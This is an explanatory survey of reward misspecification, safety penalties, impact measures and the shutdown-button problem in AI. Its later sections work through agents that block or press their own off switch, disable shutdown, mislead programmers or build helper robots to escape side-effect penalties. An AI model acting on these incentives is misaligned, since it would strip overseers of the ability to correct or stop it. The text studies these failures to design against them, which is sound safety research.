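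Designers can add terms that a reward is missing, but the new terms may overlap with the old ones. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the reward counts a dented bumper twice. Knox and colleagues recommend separating overlapping terms so that each kind of damage counts once.

### Attributes that the objective leaves out

A driving reward that includes progress but not passengers' comfort may produce a car that accelerates and brakes hard. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general theorem about such omissions. In its model, people care about L attributes of the world and are better off whenever any of them rises. The attributes compete for limited resources, so eventually one can rise only if another falls. Designers can include only J of the attributes in the robot's objective, where J is less than L. The robot then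 increases that objective until it is as close as possible to the highest value the resources allow.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, and their utility is the sum of these four values. The squares of the values can total at most 100. Revenue and quality are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers include only those two in the system's objective. In the following illustration, revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, the two values in each pair stay equal, and no value can fall below 0.

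| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | System's objective | People's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system makes people better off at first, but its objective keeps rising after their utility has peaked, and they end up worse off than when they started.

As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the robot can lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher. If this process converges, every omitted attribute must therefore end at its minimum.

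That outcome need not be terrible. In the example, utility falls only from 16 to 14.1. The main theorem gives conditions under which utility falls below any given level. At least one omitted attribute must be able to get bad enough, and moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second condition usually holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or takes more resources than the last. It fails if, for example, people always value one attribute twice as much as another and can always trade them one for one. A robot that maximised the more valuable attribute would then make people better off indefinitely, even though its objective left out the other.

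One remedy is to limit optimisation. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among several discussions of this idea. Stopping the recommender when all four attributes reach 5 would maximise people's utility. But nothing in the system's objective indicates when to stop, so someone would have to notice that diversity and well-being had fallen far enough, and the designers left out well-being because it was so hard to measure.

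Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also considered a robot that leaves unchanged every attribute its objective omits. Any gain in its objective is then a real gain for people. General penalties for side effects are meant to make robots behave this way, but it is hard to make a robot preserve a large and unknown set of things.

Their other remedy is to update the objective as the robot works. At each update, people include the J attributes for which a little more of the shared resources would add the most utility. At the start of the example, these are revenue and quality, where a small amount of resources adds seven times as much utility as it would for diversity or well-being. When all four attributes reach 5, this advantage is gone and people should stop the system. If they stop it too late, they should switch the objective to diversity and well-being.

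This gives some support to designers who keep correcting an objective, although these corrections replace terms rather than add to a growing list. It also depends on strong assumptions. People have to know which attributes matter most at each moment, and the robot has to change the world slowly compared with how often they update its objective. The robot must not interfere with those updates, and it must not waste resources. If it might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

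## When a penalty is large enough to guarantee safety

A large enough penalty can sometimes rule out a failure. The cleaning robot earned 10 points for a clean room, and with a penalty coefficient of 5 it still broke the vase when going around it took 100 steps. With a coefficient of 10, it would never break a vase. The breakage comes before the reward, so discounting shrinks the 10 points more than the penalty. A run with a broken vase therefore always scores below zero, while a run without a breakage scores at least zero, however long the path.

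Several research groups have worked out how large a penalty must be to guarantee safety in more general settings. Their results are theorems, so a penalty can sometimes provide a formal guarantee. But the theorems depend on assumptions about the environment, and someone has to specify the failures in advance. Other researchers think designers should use constraints instead of fixed penalties for firm requirements.

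### How the time to failure sets the penalty

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give the example of a car approaching a pedestrian. The failure is the collision, but the car may already be too close and too fast for braking to prevent it. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but every possible sequence of actions leads to one. They assume that a failure always follows within some fixed number of steps, H, of entering an irrecoverable state. For the car, H is at most the number of steps it takes to stop.

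Suppose the reward at each step lies between r_min and r_max, and after a failure the agent receives −C at every step forever. If the agent takes an unsafe action, the best it can hope for is r_max for H steps and then −C forever. With discounting, that is worth

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ)

If it takes a safe action, it can avoid failure forever. Even if it receives only the minimum reward at every step, that is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore always better if the first quantity is smaller than the second, which rearranges to

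C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

For example, let rewards run from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99 and H = 10. Ten steps at the maximum reward are worth 9.56, and the endless penalty that follows subtracts 90.4 × C. The safe action is worth at least 0, so C has to exceed 9.56/90.4, or about 0.1.

| Steps to failure, H | Smallest sufficient C, charged at every step | Equivalent single charge at the failure |
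|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 300 | 19.4 | 1,940 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,100 |

The values of C look small because the agent incurs the penalty at every step from the failure onward. A one-time penalty at the moment of failure would have to be 1/(1 − γ) times as large, which is 100 times here. Both columns grow exponentially with H because discounting shrinks distant penalties. The vase that took 300 steps to fall off its shelf would need a one-time penalty of almost 2,000 points, in a task where the reward is at most 1 point per step.

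This bound comes from comparing the best conceivable unsafe run with the worst conceivable safe one, so a smaller penalty may be enough in a particular environment.

The theorem assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, and that an engineer has specified which states count as failures. The engineer does not have to specify which states are irrecoverable, and usually couldn't without knowing in detail how the system moves. The guarantee applies to the optimal policy, which an agent can compute only if it knows the consequences of its actions.

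Thomas and colleagues therefore extended the result to agents that learn a model of their environment. The model predicts a set of possible next states, and the theorem requires the set to always contain the true next state. The agent judges each action by the worst outcome the model predicts. If at least one action still scores r_min/(1 − γ) or more, the agent's chosen action is safe. In unfamiliar situations, the sets may have to be so large that no action scores this well, and then the theorem does not guarantee safety.

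The tested algorithm is less strict. It learns several neural-network models, which may all be wrong, and averages over their predictions because judging by the worst one made the agent explore too little. It also looks 10 steps ahead without knowing the true H. On four simulated walking or running robots, it earned at least as much reward as four other safe-learning methods, with a fraction of their safety violations. At least two of those methods used constraints, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using penalties instead of constraints, because none of the four could plan ahead with a learned model.

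### Why a larger penalty need not spoil the task

*Safe Value Functions* proves a similar theorem for a penalty applied once, when the agent fails. If actions have predictable results and there is an upper limit on the time to failure, there is a finite threshold above which the penalty makes every optimal controller avoid failure whenever possible and do the task as well as any safe controller could. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, since it doesn't affect a controller that never fails.

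In one of the paper's examples, a robot on a shelf has a badly designed reward. It loses 1 point per unit of time until it reaches the far end of the shelf, and it gains 1 point per unit of time while falling off the near end. With the paper's settings, a penalty above 4.4 for hitting the floor keeps the robot on the shelf if the fall takes one unit of time. By the same formula, the threshold is 39 for a fall of three units and 295 for a fall of five. The paper therefore suggests that if one unsafe state leads to another, designers should penalise the earlier one, because a penalty for going over the edge can be much smaller than a penalty for hitting the floor.

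The threshold also depends on the rest of the reward. In another example, a simulated satellite must neither crash nor drift out of radio range. If it earns a reward only for resting in the target orbit, any penalty above zero is enough. With a shaping reward for being near the right distance, regardless of speed, the threshold was 111. When the researchers instead subtracted reward for high speed and thruster use, it was 136. A penalty that was large enough when the designers chose it may therefore become too small after they add an unrelated term, which is a problem for objectives that designers repeatedly patch with new terms.

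The theorem does not extend to requirements that tolerate some risk. The paper gives an example in which the best policy within the permitted risk takes a dangerous action with probability 0.1, but no penalty makes that policy score higher than all others. The highest-scoring policy always takes the action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability from 0 to 1 scores the same, so training might produce any of them.

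The proof also doesn't cover neural network controllers. It requires that the values of safe states not depend on the values of unsafe ones, but in a network, adjusting one state's estimated value also changes the estimates for others. Whether some finite penalty is enough for these controllers is an open question.

If actions have random results, there may be no policy that is certain to avoid failure. To set a penalty that makes failure as unlikely as possible, *ROSARL* multiplies the range of the rewards by the longest average time that any policy takes to finish the task, then divides by a measure of how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. If rewards run from −1 to 0, the longest average time is 10 steps and the measure is 0.1, the penalty is 100. The longest average time and the measure are hard to find in practice, so the agent estimates the penalty as it learns.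 The theorems also don't cover the effect of large penalties on learning speed. In a small grid world with a pool of lava, agents with larger penalties fell in less often but took longer to learn.

### Penalties for failures that rarely happen

A penalty has little effect on a policy that fails very rarely. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) study an AI agent that at each step either acts on its own or asks for oversight, while a human chooses either to trust the agent or to oversee it. The action is checked only if the agent asks and the human oversees. The agent and the human share a reward that subtracts c_ask whenever the agent asks, c_over whenever the human oversees, and λ whenever the agent carries out an unsafe action.

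Their theorem requires a number η (eta) above zero such that every policy that is unsafe at all has a probability of at least η of ever doing something unsafe. Here a policy covers the behaviour of both the agent and the human. If

λ > (c_ask + c_over) / ((1 − γ)η)

then, they claim, every policy with the highest possible score is safe, and it uses as little oversight as any safe policy can. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 0.1 each for asking and overseeing, constant oversight costs 20 points in total, so λ has to exceed 20/η.

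Suppose an agent that never asks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever doing something unsafe. If λ is 50, its expected penalty is at most 0.05 points. If safety required constant oversight, skipping it would save 20 points, so the unsafe policy would score much better. λ would have to exceed 20,000 for the safe policy to score higher. Unless unsafe policies have some minimum probability of failing, there might always be one that fails too rarely for the penalty to matter.

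That minimum is a strong assumption. If the agent passes a dangerous point only once and can act at random, its probability of skipping the check there can be arbitrarily small, so no single positive η covers every unsafe policy. The proof also seems to need a limit on how late a violation can occur, because it applies the full penalty λ to every violation. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a violation 300 steps away is discounted to about 5% of λ.

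In a grid-world test with λ = 50, the share of violations fell from about 15% to zero after 2,500 rounds of training. This is encouraging but does not confirm the theorem, which is about the best possible pair of policies. The learning method is only guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the human can do better by changing policy alone, and an equilibrium may score below the best pair.

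All of these results assume that the designers can recognise a failure. Thomas and colleagues and *Safe Value Functions* both require a set of failure states, and Overman and Bayati require a list of unsafe actions for every state, which is usually more work. The theorems establish how large the penalty must be, but the designers still have to decide what to penalise. If they leave states with broken blue vases out of the failure set, the robot may still break one, however large the penalty.

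### A problem that no fixed coefficient solves

In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue that designers of neural networks should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. In this common practice, designers multiply a quantity, such as a measure of unfairness or the size of the network, by a fixed coefficient and add it to the loss, the number that training is meant to minimize.

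One of their examples is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to the requirement that sin x is at most some limit, here 0.5. As x rises, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best choice is the largest x that the requirement allows. This is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is 0.87. The version with a penalty is to minimise

cos x + c sin x

for some fixed c.

| Coefficient c | Loss at x = 0 | Loss at x = π/6 | Loss at x = π/2 | Best x |
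|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 | π/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 | 0 or π/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 | 0 |

For every c ≥ 0, this sum is concave between 0 and π/2, so its minimum is at one of those endpoints and never at π/6. A small c puts the minimum at π/2, which violates the requirement. A large c puts it at 0, which meets the requirement with far more room than necessary but gives the worst possible value of cos x.

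This does not contradict the theorems about large penalties. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties that apply only to a violation. One could instead minimise

cos x + c × max(0, sin x − 0.5)

which adds nothing until sin x exceeds the limit. With c = 2, the loss is 1 at x = 0, 0.87 at π/6 and 1 at π/2, so π/6 is now the best choice, as it is for any c above √3. The penalties for crashing or falling off a shelf are also of this kind, because the agent pays nothing until it fails. The criticism applies when designers want to keep a quantity below some level but penalise all of it. In reinforcement learning, the limit is often on an average over many runs, and then the repair is harder, because the reward for a single step cannot depend on how far that average exceeds the limit.

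### Seven training runs

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a neural network had to work with at most half of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. One coefficient left 25% of the parameters in use and another left 85%. They then repeatedly tried a coefficient between the two closest so far, and came within one percentage point of the target after five more attempts. The search took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can reach the target in one.

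In another experiment, a classifier had to give one of its two classes an average probability of at least 70%. The researchers tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a coefficient that works. A constrained method hit the target with 15 of the 20 values they tried for its own adjustable parameter. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest coefficient that met the requirement.

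Their other objection is that penalties make it harder to hold developers accountable. A constraint sets a level, such as a fairness gap of zero, and anyone can check whether the finished model meets it. A developer who relaxes the constraint has to change that number in the specification. With a penalty, the developer can relax the requirement just as much by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning. If people then judge the model only by its accuracy, they may not notice that it has become less fair. A penalty doesn't require anyone to choose a target, but a developer could still publish one and measure the result, which would remove much of the objection.

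### The Lagrangian method

The constrained method in these experiments is the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the coefficient during training. If f is the loss for the task, g is the quantity to limit and ε (epsilon) is the limit, the method works with

L = f(x) + λ(g(x) − ε)

where x stands for everything that training can change. Here λ is the multiplier, which plays the part of the penalty coefficient and usually starts at zero. In each round, the algorithm measures g(x) − ε, the amount by which the system exceeds the limit. It multiplies this by a step size and adds the result to λ, which it never lets fall below zero. Then it changes x slightly in the direction that lowers L. While the system violates the limit, λ keeps rising and the violation costs more. If the system is comfortably within the limit, λ falls and training can concentrate on the task.

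Suppose a robot works best at 3 metres per second, its loss at speed x is (x − 3)², and the speed limit is 1 metre per second. The step size is 1, and each round computes the best speed for the current multiplier λ, so x = 3 − λ/2.

| Round | Multiplier λ | Speed | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 |

The excess halves each time, so the speed approaches 1 and the multiplier approaches 4. A fixed coefficient of 4 would have given the right speed immediately, but the designers would have had to know that number. The right coefficient also depends on the robot, even when the limit is still 1. For a robot that works best at 5 metres per second, the right coefficient is 8, and a coefficient of 4 would let it drive at 3.

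The method added little training time in two of the experiments by Ramirez and colleagues, about 5% in one and less than 2% in the other. However, its simplest version fails on their cosine example, because for any given multiplier the best x is still at one of the ends. They had to damp the changes in the multiplier, and with enough damping the method found the right answer at every limit they tested.

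### Difficulties with constrained training

With constraints, designers don't have to search for the right coefficient, and the limit they choose often has a physical meaning. An engineer can look up a motor's torque limit, but not a penalty coefficient for torque. Designers still have to think of each constraint, just as they would each penalty.

Some experiments also favour penalties. *Safe Value Functions* cites a benchmark of simulated robots in which penalty methods found controllers that met the constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems. One reason may be that constrained training is difficult. Ramirez and colleagues admit that it can oscillate or even diverge, and that damping it adds more parameters to tune. Neural networks also usually learn from small batches of data, which give the algorithm only a noisy estimate of whether the system meets the limit.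 Ramirez and colleagues see these problems as reasons to improve constrained methods rather than replace the requirement with a penalty, but they still recommend penalties for preferences that designers are willing to trade against performance.

A system may meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. For example, a classifier might have no fairness gap among the people in its training set and a large one among the people who later use it. Penalties have this problem too, because a coefficient that produces the right behaviour in training may not do so elsewhere. The theorems about large penalties do not solve it, since they apply to the best policy for a specified environment. Proofs about finished systems instead apply to the particular network that training produced.

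## One general penalty for side effects instead of many specific ones

Even a very large penalty prevents only the failures that someone has listed. Designers could instead give the robot a single penalty for any change it makes to the world. They then wouldn't have to think of vases or power cords, and the robot would clean the room while leaving everything else roughly as it was.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed this for very powerful systems. Their objective is

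U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ (mu) sets the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on u, so that the system cannot justify an ever larger impact by ever greater success.

R is hard to define because everything a system does changes something, if only the positions of some air molecules. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world in which the system is on with the world in which nobody managed to turn it on. Designers choose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The system estimates the probability of each combination of values in both worlds, and R is the largest difference between the two probabilities. None of the quantities matters much, but a system could hardly take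 over the world without disturbing many of them.

With so many quantities, however, the largest difference can stay tiny even when the system changes a great deal. Suppose there are 100 quantities, each equally likely to be high or low if the system is off, so each combination has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the system takes control of 50 of them and leaves the rest to chance, the most likely combinations have a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, and R is only about 10⁻¹⁵. Adding up the differences over all combinations would solve this, because the total would be close to its maximum. The formula was one of several candidates, and Armstrong and Levinstein allowed for softer versions of it.

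They were also unsure how to set μ. Designers could start with a value so high that the system does nothing, then lower it until the system does something useful. But they might lower it a million times without effect, then find that the next reduction permits something dangerous. There may be no safe value, because news that the system had done anything could itself change economic policy or the development of AI.

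Armstrong and Levinstein therefore suggested exemptions. Designers could leave the content of one message out of R, though the message could then be dangerous. Two systems could each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser to deflect an asteroid, with each considering only worlds in which the other is off. The laser misses in those worlds, so supplying one coordinate has little impact. This stops working if the systems detect each other. Several low-impact systems might also have a large impact together, so Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each indifferent to the others. They call this a patch, and point out that people stop patching when they run out of objections, which may happen before the idea is safe.

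### Comparison states and reachability

Later researchers tried simpler measures on robots in small simulated worlds. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* separates the choice of what to compare the world with from the choice of how to measure the difference. At each step the robot receives

r − β × d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the actual state, s′ is the comparison state, d measures the difference and β (beta) is the penalty coefficient.

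The comparison state can be the robot's starting state. It can also be the state that would exist now if the robot had done nothing since the start (the inaction baseline), or if it had done nothing in just the latest step (the stepwise inaction baseline).

A simple choice for d is whether the robot can still get back to s′. But this gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of access over all n possible states x:

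d(s; s′) = (1/n) × Σ max(0, ρ(s′, x) − ρ(s, x))

Here ρ(s, x) (rho) is the robot's highest possible probability of ever reaching state x from state s. A discounted version also lowers ρ for states that take longer to reach.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measures changes in what the robot could achieve. Designers supply some auxiliary rewards, which can be random and need not resemble what they want. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted sum of auxiliary reward i that the robot could collect if it took action a now and then pursued that reward as well as possible. The robot's reward becomes

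r − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, nothing)

where λ is the penalty coefficient. Spilled paint and broken machines get in the way of many goals, so a robot that keeps arbitrary goals attainable will probably keep the designers' true goal attainable too.

### A box in a corner

In an invented example, a box blocks a robot's way. The robot can push the box into a corner, where it stays forever, or take a longer route and push it to the right, onto open floor. From there the robot can push the box back, but doing so leaves the robot stuck on the far side. This gives four states: the start, the box on open floor, the box back in place with the robot behind it, and the box in the corner.

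All four states are reachable from the start. After pushing the box right, the robot can reach every state except the start, so the relative reachability penalty is 1/4. After pushing it into the corner, the robot can no longer reach three states, so the penalty is 3/4. A penalty for being unable to return to the start would be 1 in both cases, so it would give the robot no reason to take the longer way. If the robot scores 2 points less by taking the longer way and receives the penalty once, relative reachability makes the longer way the better choice for any β above 4.

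For attainable utility preservation, suppose three auxiliary rewards each give 1 point for every step the box spends in a particular place. A push takes one step, and the discount factor is 0.9, so collecting a point at every step forever is worth 10 points.

| Auxiliary reward for the box being | Do nothing | Push right | Push into corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| In its original place | 10 | 9.1 | 1 |
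| On open floor | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| In the corner | 8.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Total change from doing nothing | 0 | 1.8 | 18 |
| Total change divided by 26.2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.69 |

The divisor is the sum of the values for doing nothing. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is about 0.05 points for pushing the box right and 0.46 for pushing it into the corner. Pushing it into the corner also makes one auxiliary goal easier, and the formula counts that gain as a change.

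### Sushi, a rescued vase and a winding road

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tested these measures on robots that learned over 10,000 episodes in small grids. A score hidden from the robot was 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad one. In a grid much like the box example, robots with no penalty scored 0, and so did robots with the penalty for being unable to return. Robots with the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty scored close to 1 with every comparison state. The results are averages over 20 runs, using the best of eight values of β for each penalty. The researchers chose those values using the hidden score, which real designers would not have.

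Comparing with the starting state can make a robot block changes made by others. In another grid, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer, and the robot can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Robots without a penalty scored 0.8. With either measure and the starting state as the comparison, they scored 0 because they stopped the customer from eating the sushi, which is an irreversible change. The inaction baseline corrects this because the customer also eats the sushi when the robot does nothing. The same correction applies to every change that would have happened without the robot.

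But the inaction baseline can make a robot undo its own work. In a third grid, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the robot earns 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot keeps getting penalized after saving it. Robots with the discounted relative reachability penalty collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. They scored 0, compared with 0.98 for robots without a penalty.

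Stepwise inaction corrects this by penalizing each action only once, when the robot takes it. This removes the incentive to undo good work, but also any incentive to tidy up. A robot that moves a chair to get past gains nothing by putting it back.

It also misses delayed effects. If the robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact at the next step, and by the time it breaks, it would break even if the robot did nothing. The fix is to simulate both taking the action and doing nothing, with the robot inactive afterwards in each case. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can disable its off switch, with one auxiliary reward that gives a point for each step the robot stays on. A one-step comparison sets the penalty for disabling the switch at 1 point before scaling, because a robot that did nothing could still disable it at the next step. If the simulation continues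 until the robot would be shut down, the penalty rises to 250 with their discount factor of 0.996. The fix works only as far ahead as the simulation is accurate.

Doing nothing can also be a bad standard. If a robot driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash and the coffee in it will spill anyway, so the robot gets no penalty for spilling it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* suggests a better default, such as following the road, but acknowledges that this is hard to define without reference to the task. Designers would have to add a special case for each kind of task.

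Turner and colleagues tested their method in five grids, where robots could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, return a rescued vase to its belt or stop a pallet from reaching someone. The robots planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world and used 30 random auxiliary rewards. The full method passed all five tests, while relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests. Each variant that changed one design choice failed at least one test. For example, a robot penalised only for losses disabled the off switch, because staying on only increased what it could achieve. Penalising gains as well fixed this, but it can also discourage useful changes.

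Five auxiliary rewards were enough to keep the robot from pushing the crate into the corner, which is encouraging because none of them described that failure. But the researchers built each grid to test a known problem, so passing all five grids is only weak evidence that the penalty prevents unknown ones. When the penalty coefficient λ was above 1, robots never reached the task's goal, because doing so ended the episode and made every auxiliary goal unattainable.

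### A helper that escapes the penalty

Attainable utility preservation measures only what the robot itself could achieve, so a robot might avoid the penalty by building a second robot to act for it. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is for pressing a red button 8 steps away. The robot builds a helper and programs it to stay still if the robot heads straight for the button, and otherwise to do whatever serves the robot's goal. The robot could still reach the button in 8 steps throughout the construction, so building the helper incurs no penalty. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing, which always has a penalty of zero under stepwise inaction, however much damage the helper does.

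Simulating the future with the builder inactive partly solves the problem. The simulation then includes the helper's actions, so the helper can no longer press the button without a penalty, but it can still go places the builder can't go without one. Suppose the builder is penalized for getting closer to the button than it was at the start, and avoiding this makes its trip to the goal 28 steps long. A helper can go past the button and arrive in 9. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.75 after 28 steps and 0.91 after 9, so the builder earns more by building the helper if construction takes fewer than 19 steps.

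Designers could add the helper's abilities to the builder's, but they would then need a list of what counts as a helper. A boulder that the robot sets rolling can also do damage, yet it makes no sense to ask how well a boulder could pursue the button. Penalizing lost abilities still works to some extent. If the builder gives the helper its only pair of legs, the builder can no longer reach the button and is penalized, unless the helper obeys its orders. The argument assumes a robot that can build and program another, whereas the robots in Turner's five grids could only move or stand still.

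### The test in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a larger test environment based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells live or die depending on their neighbours and a small disturbance can spread chaotically. It suggested that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife. The agents saw 25 by 25 cells at a time and earned rewards for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The rewards ignored green cells, and side effects were changes to green patterns compared with how those patterns would have developed without the agent.

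The researchers used a single auxiliary reward. To create it, they had an agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a neural network to compress the agent's views into one number, which became the reward. They usually trained agents on four random sets of eight levels, with five runs for each set. Most agents trained for five million steps in total.

| Task | Side effects, compared with an agent trained without the penalty | Task reward, compared with the same agent |
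|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

A cruder method penalized agents for every cell that differed from its starting value. In the second and third tasks, where nothing changed by itself, these agents caused fewer side effects but earned less reward. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agents usually wandered about and earned no reward, so the starting state was again a poor baseline.

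These agents still caused side effects when tested on the levels where they had trained. Side effects tended to increase with the number of levels, although they stayed below those of the unpenalised agent. With a large enough penalty coefficient, agents stopped moving. The penalty also doesn't prevent damage during training.

Turner later added a note to his web post *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, calling it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals. He now thinks rewards mainly adjust a network during training, which would be another reason a trained agent may not follow the policy that scores best on its objective.

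### Proofs and recent work

The theorems about these measures do not prove that the measures make a robot safe. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* proves how its definitions of reachability relate to one another, for example that the discounted version approaches the undiscounted one as the discount factor approaches 1. Turner and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under standard assumptions, the penalty and the values the robot learns converge with enough training. In the SafeLife paper, they proved that an agent that can still return to the initial state has lost only a limited amount of value under the designers' true objective. But many changes are irreversible, so agents often cannot return. Researchers only observed, in the gridworlds and SafeLife, that a few arbitrary auxiliary goals can protect the true one.

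Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, still found low impact hard to define formally. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), impact measures work only in relatively simple environments such as gridworlds, partly because they require observing the state of the world. SafeLife is a partial exception, since its agents saw only part of the grid. Researchers continue to use the idea on a small scale. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses stepwise inaction as the baseline for its side-effect penalty, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes doing nothing as the usual comparison in this literature.

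In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) replace the auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers and adjust the penalty coefficient after each outcome. They prove an upper bound on the long-run rate of bad outcomes. Their basic theorem assumes that the default action is always safe and that someone observes every outcome. They consider the method poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

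*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A robot that locks a door and keeps the key can still go anywhere, but it has taken that option away from the person on the other side.

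## The shutdown button: successive repairs and a proof

One of the gridworlds for side-effect penalties tested whether a robot would disable its own off switch. Researchers have also studied the off switch as a separate problem, first by repeatedly repairing the objective and later by attempting a proof. They want an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and does not interfere with the button before then.

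### Ten points for running, none for stopping

Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 points if it keeps running and 0 if it stops, and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, block it or press it, and blocking or pressing it subtracts 0.1 points. Leaving the button alone earns 5 points on average and blocking it earns 9.9, so the agent blocks it. It would do this even if it valued only the points and not its own survival. The programmers might therefore add a reward for shutting down.

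| Reward for stopping | Leave the button alone | Block it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| 11 | 10.5 | 9.9 | 10.9 |

If the reward for stopping is 11, the agent presses its own button. If it cannot reach the button, it may do something harmful to get the programmers to press it. The agent leaves the button alone only if the reward is between 9.8 and 10.2, and this range shrinks as the agent loses less reward by interfering. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) prove the general version in *Corrigibility*. If the agent can give up some reward to make a press less likely, it will do so when the reward for stopping is low enough. If it can give up some reward to make a press more likely, it will do so when the reward for stopping is high enough.

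The right reward for stopping also changes as the agent works. A reward of 10 is far too low if good luck raises the task's value to 30 points, and too high if the task goes badly and is worth only 4.

### Penalties for resistance and five conditions

Another simple repair is to penalise the agent for blocking the button, deceiving its programmers or building new agents without buttons. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still benefit from misleading its programmers, so it would search for ways to influence them that the definition of deception does not cover. They think designers should not build a system that runs such a search, even if the designers expect it to find nothing. They point out that nobody fixes a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

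They also considered making the agent uncertain about its objective. An agent meant to maximise people's satisfaction might then try to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy them more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people.

They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. For the shutdown button, they want an objective that meets five conditions:

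1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, or new versions of itself, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises its normal objective.

### Compensating the agent for shutting down

The most developed repair is utility indifference, which pays the agent exactly what it loses by stopping. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI system that turns against people. The system would normally try to seize the detonator. Armstrong lets a random event X decide whether the explosives go off. If they do, the system's new utility v is

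v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

where u is its original utility, U(E₁) is the utility it expected if the explosives went off, and U(E₀) is the utility it expected if they did not. If it expected 0 from the explosion and 10 from carrying on, it now gets 0 − 0 + 10 = 10 either way. If its prospects improve to 30, the compensation rises to 30 too. The designers don't need to understand u, which is the main attraction of the method.

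Soares and colleagues, who include Armstrong, adapt this to the button. The agent takes an action a, then the programmers either press the button or don't, and then the agent acts again. If nobody presses, its objective is the normal one, U_N. If somebody does, its objective is U_S + f(a), where U_S rewards shutting down and the correction term is

f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

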